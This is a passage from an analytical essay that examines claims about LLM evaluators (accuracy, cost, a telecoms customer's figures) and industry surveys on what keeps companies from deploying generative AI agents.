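Small models prompted as judges can do better than this. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports results for nine of them, with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. The best, Qwen3.5-9B, had AUROCs of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.79 on three datasets. Two years earlier, GPT-3.5 hardly beat guessing on RAGBench, though the comparison is rough because the datasets differ. A company may now be able to get a fairly good evaluator without training one.

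The nearest match to Chatterji's 70% is in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), where two simply prompted Llama-2 models were 67% and 73% accurate on RAGTruth. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Chatterji was talking about GPT-5. These tests support his general point that hallucinations are hard to detect, but results vary too widely between datasets for 70%, or any other single figure, to be representative.

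Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the benchmark's labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used strong language models to label hallucinations again, then had people judge between the new labels and the original ones. It concluded that fixed benchmark labels are a limited guide. If 7% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect evaluator will score 93%, and one that scores 95% must match some of the wrong labels.

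### From a few comments to 95%

Chatterji mentioned no test of the 95% accuracy figure on fresh labelled examples. A handful of examples would be too few to confirm it, because a judge that is still 70% accurate would get five out of five right about one time in six.

*Evals You Can Trust Without the Bill*, by Palackel and Lacey, describes Galileo's tool for training small evaluators. The tool takes 300 to 500 labelled examples, uses 10 to 20% of them to generate thousands of synthetic training examples, and keeps the rest for testing. This is sound practice, but the test set also needs enough failures. If 5% of 300 test examples are bad, an evaluator that catches 14 of the 15 bad ones could have a true recall anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%. Palackel and Lacey say that the most valuable evaluators detect much rarer events, such as a policy violation in 0.3% of conversations, so a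 team would have to collect bad examples deliberately.

They also acknowledge that the small model inherits the errors of the judge that supervised its training data. Splunk now says a few dozen expert labels are enough to start, and checks the new evaluator by comparing it with the customer's LLM judge on conversations new to both. The customer then reviews the cases where the two disagree. This review will miss any mistake the small model has picked up from the judge, because the two will agree.

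### Cheaper and faster

The claim that small evaluators are cheaper is better supported. In 2024, Belyi and colleagues estimated that Luna could check ten queries a second for $1,750 a month, against $59,616 for GPT-3.5. Goel and colleagues put the cost of 1,000 evaluations, each of about 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), at $0.01 with Luna-2 and $3.60 with GPT-4.1. Luna-2 took 0.15 seconds per evaluation and GPT-4.1 took three. Elsewhere in the paper they put the saving at a factor of only 80 or 100, but a small model that produces one word obviously costs far less to run than a large one that writes out its reasoning. Outside Galileo, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, built evaluators with under a billion parameters to approximate LLM judges, which they found costly and sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

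Whether the expensive judge is affordable depends on the volume of checks. Palackel and Lacey estimate that evaluating an agent that handles 1,000 tasks an hour, on five metrics at five cents each, would cost $180,000 a month. At the GPT-4.1 price in Goel and colleagues' table, the same checks would cost about $13,000. Five cents would pay for GPT-4.1 to read about 25,000 tokens, which is possible for a long agent run but much more than a typical chatbot reply needs. GPT-4.1 mini would cut the $13,000 to about $2,700, but Goel and colleagues leave it out of their task-by-task accuracy results.

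Even Palackel and Lacey write that before release, when there is no live traffic to score, evals cost "basically nothing", perhaps a few thousand dollars a quarter.

They argue that teams should score all live traffic because a sample will miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 responses, a team that scores 5% of traffic will see one case for every 20 that happen. But scoring everything makes false alarms a problem again, because with failures this rare, only about one in 54 of the 95% evaluator's alarms would be real. For rare failures, a low false-alarm rate matters more than a low price, because someone has to read the alarms even when scoring all traffic is affordable.

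### The telecoms customer

Chatterji's main example on Chain of Thought was a large telecoms company he didn't name. He said that using GPT-4.1 as a judge had cost the company about $25 million or $26 million a year, and that Galileo's small models cut this to $350,000. Over eight months the company went from one agent to 47, with evaluators on all of its traffic, at 8,000 queries a second or more.

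These numbers are inconsistent if 8,000 queries per second is an average. The company would then handle about 252 billion queries a year, so the old bill of $26 million comes to roughly $0.0001 per query. Goel and colleagues price GPT-4.1 at $2 per million tokens. At that price, the bill would cover about 50 tokens per query, or a couple of sentences, for all the evaluators together, with nothing left for the judge's written answer. At $3.60 per 1,000 evaluations, $26 million would pay for one evaluation on about 3% of the queries.

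The new bill is too small as well. Running a single evaluator on 252 billion queries would cost $2.5 million, even at Luna-2's price of $0.01 per 1,000. Goel and colleagues also report that Luna-2 processes over 100 billion tokens a month for all of Galileo's customers, which would be about five tokens for each of this one customer's queries. The figure of 8,000 queries a second was most likely a peak, and the usual volume was far lower. The old bill may also have covered only a sample, or dated from when the company had less traffic.

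The proportional saving is still believable. Cutting a bill from $26 million to $350,000 reduces it by a factor of about 74, close to the factor of 80 in the Luna-2 paper. A price difference like that doesn't need a comparison group to be credible. But the comparison is fair only if both bills covered the same traffic and the cheaper evaluators caught as many failures, and Chatterji gave no figures on either.

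The growth to 47 agents is much weaker evidence. Models improved during those eight months, and Chatterji said that platforms for building agents proliferated in 2025. The company may also have planned to expand anyway. To isolate the effect of evaluation, one would want to compare the company with a similar one, or compare two of its divisions, where both had the same models and tools but one kept the old judge. It would also help to know how many of the 47 agents do their jobs well. If the company really was spending $26 million a year on GPT-4.1 judges before it started using Galileo, it already had an agent in use and a way of evaluating it, so its problem was the cost of expanding.

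## Surveys of what holds companies back, and the views of other vendors

One telecoms company's experience can't show whether a lack of evaluation is the largest obstacle for companies in general. Surveys cover far more companies, but respondents usually choose obstacles from a list, and evaluation is often missing from it or grouped with something else.

### Teams that already had an agent in use

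In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Most of their survey results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or in a pilot. They recruited respondents through events and an online course at Berkeley, and through social media, so the sample leans toward their own professional circle.

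The survey's claim that reliability is the top challenge is based on the 38% of respondents who ranked "Core Technical Performance" first among five categories. That is 11 of 29 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 56%. The category also covers scalability, speed and computing resources. Testing shared a different category with security and connecting the agent to older systems, so respondents could not rank evaluation by itself. Of the other 18 first-place rankings, 12 were split between that category and data problems, five went to compliance and user trust, and one went to governance.

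The wording of the question is also a problem, because respondents had to sort the categories "from most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment". A team might put reliability first because its customers care about it, even if reliability problems never delayed a release.

The interviews are more useful. Seven of the 20 teams had incomplete test coverage and relied on expert review while they built test sets from scratch. Five struggled with correctness as tasks became more complex, and five had trouble fitting the agent into older systems with their own security rules. Evaluation problems were the most common of these, which gives Chatterji's view some support. But all 20 teams had released their agents, at least as pilots, and 15 had no benchmark set (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs).

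They managed this by limiting the damage an agent could do. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything, and three ran them in isolated or simulated environments. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. One team's agent diagnoses outages and writes a report, and an engineer checks each report before deciding what to do. Chatterji argues that a company can't trust outputs it can't measure, but the engineer's check means this company doesn't have to trust the agent's reports.

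That works only while someone has time to check, and Pan and colleagues say that teams deliberately accept less capable agents to keep control. A company that can't measure its agent well may release a much more limited one, and that agent would count as a success in a survey of deployed agents.

Measurement may also affect which projects companies start. Among respondents with deployed agents, 80% wanted higher productivity and only 12% wanted to reduce risk. A team can measure productivity by timing the work, but it may have to wait a long time to learn whether risk has fallen. Pan and colleagues suggest that difficulties with verification may partly explain the imbalance. Their main results exclude people whose projects never reached a pilot, who are the people Chatterji's claim is mostly about.

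### What "quality" covers

LangChain makes software for building agents and sells LangSmith, a product for evaluating them. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 32% of respondents named quality as a barrier to production, more than any other barrier. Response time came second at 20%, but at companies with at least 2,000 employees, security came second at 24.9%. LangChain ran the public survey for two weeks in late 2025 and got 1,340 responses. About half came from people at companies with fewer than 100 employees, and 63% came from the technology industry.

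Quality here included accuracy, relevance, consistency, and keeping to the right tone or to company policy. A team could choose quality for two different reasons. It may have measured its agent, found that, say, 15% of the answers were wrong, and been unable to lower that share, in which case it needs a better model, better data or an easier task. Or it may not know how many answers are wrong, which is the problem Chatterji describes. LangChain's published results don't separate the two, but a survey could do so by asking people whose projects had stalled whether they knew the failure rate when they stopped.

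LangChain also asked what teams do, and found that 52.4% of respondents ran evaluations on test sets and 37.3% evaluated live use, while 89% had observability. Overall, 29.5% did no evaluation, compared with 22.8% of the respondents who had agents in production. Since 57% had agents in production, these figures imply that about 38% of those without them did no evaluation.

So teams in production evaluate more, either because evaluation helped them get there or because they started evaluating after release. LangChain suggests that the second explanation holds for evaluations of live use. Either way, more than a fifth of the respondents with agents in production had reached production and stayed there without evaluating anything.

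### The 95% figure

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, reported that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, a well-known figure in discussions of failed AI projects. The report drew on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviews with people at 52 organizations, and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences.

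The report's own figures imply that 75% of the organizations that piloted custom or task-specific tools failed, although news stories said that "95% of pilots fail". The report found that 60% of organizations had investigated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had succeeded, so the 95% includes organizations that never ran a pilot. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives had reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit, so one that people used every day without such an effect would count as a failure. If the percentages refer to the 52 organizations in the interviews, 5% is two or three of them.

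Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, called the MIT NANDA report confusing and compared it to clickbait. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) was less critical of the research but faulted stock traders for treating it as a verdict on AI as a whole.

Challapally and colleagues attribute the 95% to a "learning gap": the tools don't retain feedback, adapt to their context or improve with use, and they fit poorly into people's work. Anyone who cites the figure as evidence of an evaluation gap is adding their own explanation. The researchers also asked people at the 52 organizations to rate how often they met common barriers, and the published chart doesn't list evaluation. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concerns about the quality of the model's output came second. The others were poor user experience,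 lack of executive sponsorship and difficult change management.

"The GenAI Divide", a report from MIT's NANDA project, is inconsistent about what holds AI back. It lists model quality among the "myths", although its own respondents rated it the second-biggest barrier. Later it says the dominant barrier is how companies organize the work. It recommends NANDA's own framework for connecting agents as part of the solution.

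Chatterji could reply, correctly, that a tool can't learn from feedback unless someone judges its output. But in one of the report's examples, a corporate lawyer had already done that. Her organization spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, and she kept using ChatGPT for drafts because the tool's summaries were rigid and ChatGPT's were better. An evaluation might have saved her organization the money, but it wouldn't have improved the tool.

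### Vendors and the problems they solve

Other surveys about agents put different obstacles first. DataRobot (2026), which sells a platform for building agents, surveyed 413 practitioners and leaders. Jitterbit, which sells software that connects a company's systems, gives figures for companies still working toward fully automated processes. Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* reports Confluent's survey of 4,625 IT leaders in 14 countries. Confluent sells software for moving data in real time. The AI developer Anthropic gave its own figures in *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*.

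| Survey | What the company sells | Main obstacles named |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Agent-building and evaluation software | Quality 32%, response time 20% |
| Jitterbit | Integration software | Integration nearly 67%, security and compliance about 40% |
| Confluent, in Help Net Security | Data-streaming software | Skills and readiness 69%, model reliability 68%, data 66%, governance 65% |
| DataRobot | Agent platform | Security 73%, older systems 56%, operating costs 43% |
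| Anthropic | AI models | Integration 46%, data access and quality 42% |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows. Confluent's add up to 268%, so its respondents could name several obstacles, and most seem to have named nearly all of them. DataRobot's figures concern agents that can hardly be allowed to fail, so security unsurprisingly ranks first.

Several of these companies identified obstacles that they sell solutions to. Jitterbit identified integration and LangChain identified quality, while Anthropic, which sells models, found that the two biggest obstacles lie outside the model. This can happen without dishonesty, because a company tends to base its answer options on problems it knows and to survey people who already have them. Chatterji's evidence from Galileo's customers has the same weakness.

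One source, Digital Applied, does put evaluation first. It reports that 64% of leaders named evaluation gaps as a top reason why pilots fail to reach production, compared with 57% for governance and 51% for model reliability. The comparison is useful because it separates evaluation from reliability. But the 64% figure is second-hand, since Digital Applied attributes it to data from Forrester and Anaconda, so it is weak support for a claim about companies in general.

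Jitterbit also cites a June 2025 prediction by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. That is a forecast, so it isn't evidence of why projects fail.

Datadog, another vendor, takes a position close to Chatterji's. Its *State of AI Engineering* credits "effective evaluation and operational discipline" with closing the gap between a good demonstration and a dependable system. Datadog sells observability software, and its data come from the running systems of more than a thousand customers. Researchers can learn a lot from such data about how applications fail in use, but very little about why other companies never released one.

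Cisco's purchase of Galileo is evidence of demand for evaluation tools, but it doesn't establish that evaluation is the main obstacle to enterprise generative AI. Companies also pay for software to handle tasks that usually aren't their largest obstacle, such as payroll.

### Better models as the explanation

A rival explanation is that the models weren't good enough. If so, deployment should grow as they improve, and it has, though not always by much. The share of LangChain's respondents with agents in production rose from 51% to 57% in a year, and Confluent's figure rose from 29% to 32%.

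*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share that had begun scaling up agents in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller organizations, it stayed at 22%.

Large and small companies could buy the same improved models and evaluation software, so neither product can by itself explain why only the large ones moved. Large companies have more money and engineers, and more repetitive work over which to spread the cost of an agent. Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey, which sells advice on organizational change, writes in the report that the limit is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change".

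Model capability matters to the people building agents. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models, mostly the best available. Engineers tried the most powerful models they could get and chose by results, and the cost of running the models was negligible compared with the wages of the experts they assisted. This is hard to reconcile with Chatterji's description of the model as a "super commoditized" part of the system.

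But a better model doesn't always make a better agent. One team kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break its agent. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025*, a vendor survey of 95 engineering leaders with agents in production, reports that 70% of regulated companies rebuild the software around their agents at least every three months. A team without repeatable tests has to check its agent from scratch after every rebuild. This is a better argument for evaluation than any of the rankings, but it is about how fast a team can improve an agent it has already released.

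Quality was also the top concern a year earlier, in LangChain's *State of AI Agents* survey. It stayed at the top even as models improved, which might suggest that weak models aren't the whole problem, though teams may also have given the better models harder work.

In McKinsey's survey, 31% of large organizations were scaling up coding agents, and nearly a third of all respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some piece of software because they could build it with such tools. Coding therefore seems to be the best case for the capability explanation, but it is also unusually easy to check, because a developer can compile a program and run its tests within minutes. Pan and colleagues contrast this with an AI insurance agent whose developers learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

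The success of coding agents fits both explanations, and the two may overlap. AI companies can use the same automatic tests to train their models, so the ease of checking code may partly explain why models became good at writing it. That would support Chatterji's view that measurement matters, but the measurement would have happened at the company that trained the model, long before any customer bought an evaluation tool.

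### Working without formal evaluations

The 15 teams without benchmark sets relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from two groups of users given different versions. One of the 20 teams used no automated checks and adjusted its agent by hand for each client. LangChain noticed something similar in conversations with smaller companies, which tended to release their agents and judge the results by "just looking at the data".

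This way of working suits coding agents particularly well. The engineers who build one can use it all day and can recognize good code, so they will find many of its failures before anyone writes a test. The developers of an AI agent for insurance claims don't process claims for a living, so they need experts to tell them what a good output looks like.

Whether these teams are counterexamples to Chatterji's view depends on what counts as evaluation. An A/B test is a repeatable measurement, and its advantage over an LLM judge is that it measures what users do. If A/B tests count, nearly every successful team evaluates, though many do so without the kind of product Galileo sold. If only test sets and evaluators count, most of the interviewed teams released an agent without a central part of what Chatterji recommends.

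The people who favour formal evaluation disagree mainly about how soon to automate it. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach evaluation for a living, start by reading failures by hand. LangChain recommends LLM judges for breadth and human review for depth, and 59.8% of its survey respondents use human review while 53.3% use LLM judges. Chatterji also begins with experts, but he wants to use their corrections to build small models that score all traffic.

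In practice, teams are closer to Husain and Shankar's approach. Of the 31 people who answered Pan and colleagues' question about checking methods, 74% relied on human review and 52% used models to check outputs. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also used human review. Some had the judge score its confidence in each response, then sent experts the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample can reveal mistakes that the judge makes with high confidence.

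Pan and colleagues think human review may last as a deliberate part of the design, though it gets harder to sustain as volume grows.

### Scores and results

Evaluators score outputs, but a company usually wants results such as lower costs or more sales. An agent's summaries can be accurate and complete without producing those results if nobody reads them.

Challapally and colleagues found that successful buyers judged AI tools by their effect on operations and not by model benchmarks. That can be difficult. A procurement executive at a large drug company told them that a tool might help scientists get their equipment faster, but that this was several steps removed from profit. Challapally and colleagues say that sales and marketing attract the most AI spending partly because their results are easy to count. (They put the share at about 70% in one place and 50% in another, and both figures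 come from asking executives to divide an imaginary $100.)

McKinsey's survey has a similar gap. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same share as the year before. Better scoring of outputs wouldn't necessarily help, because users already find the outputs useful. Companies may need to reorganize work so that the hours saved lower costs or increase sales.

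Tinkoff and colleagues also compared 92 "high performers" with everyone else and found them twice as likely to have a defined process for measuring the effect of their AI projects. The comparison is partly circular, which weakens it as evidence for measurement. To qualify as a high performer, a respondent had to attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI, which is much easier for a company that measures AI's effect. A company that gained just as much from AI but never tracked the gain could easily have been counted in the other group.

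Many teams don't measure whether their agent is an improvement. Of the 31 respondents who answered Pan and colleagues' question about this, 12 (39%) had compared their agent with the software or people it might replace. Of those 12, 83% preferred the agent. Most of those who hadn't made the comparison couldn't say how much better the agent was than what they had before.
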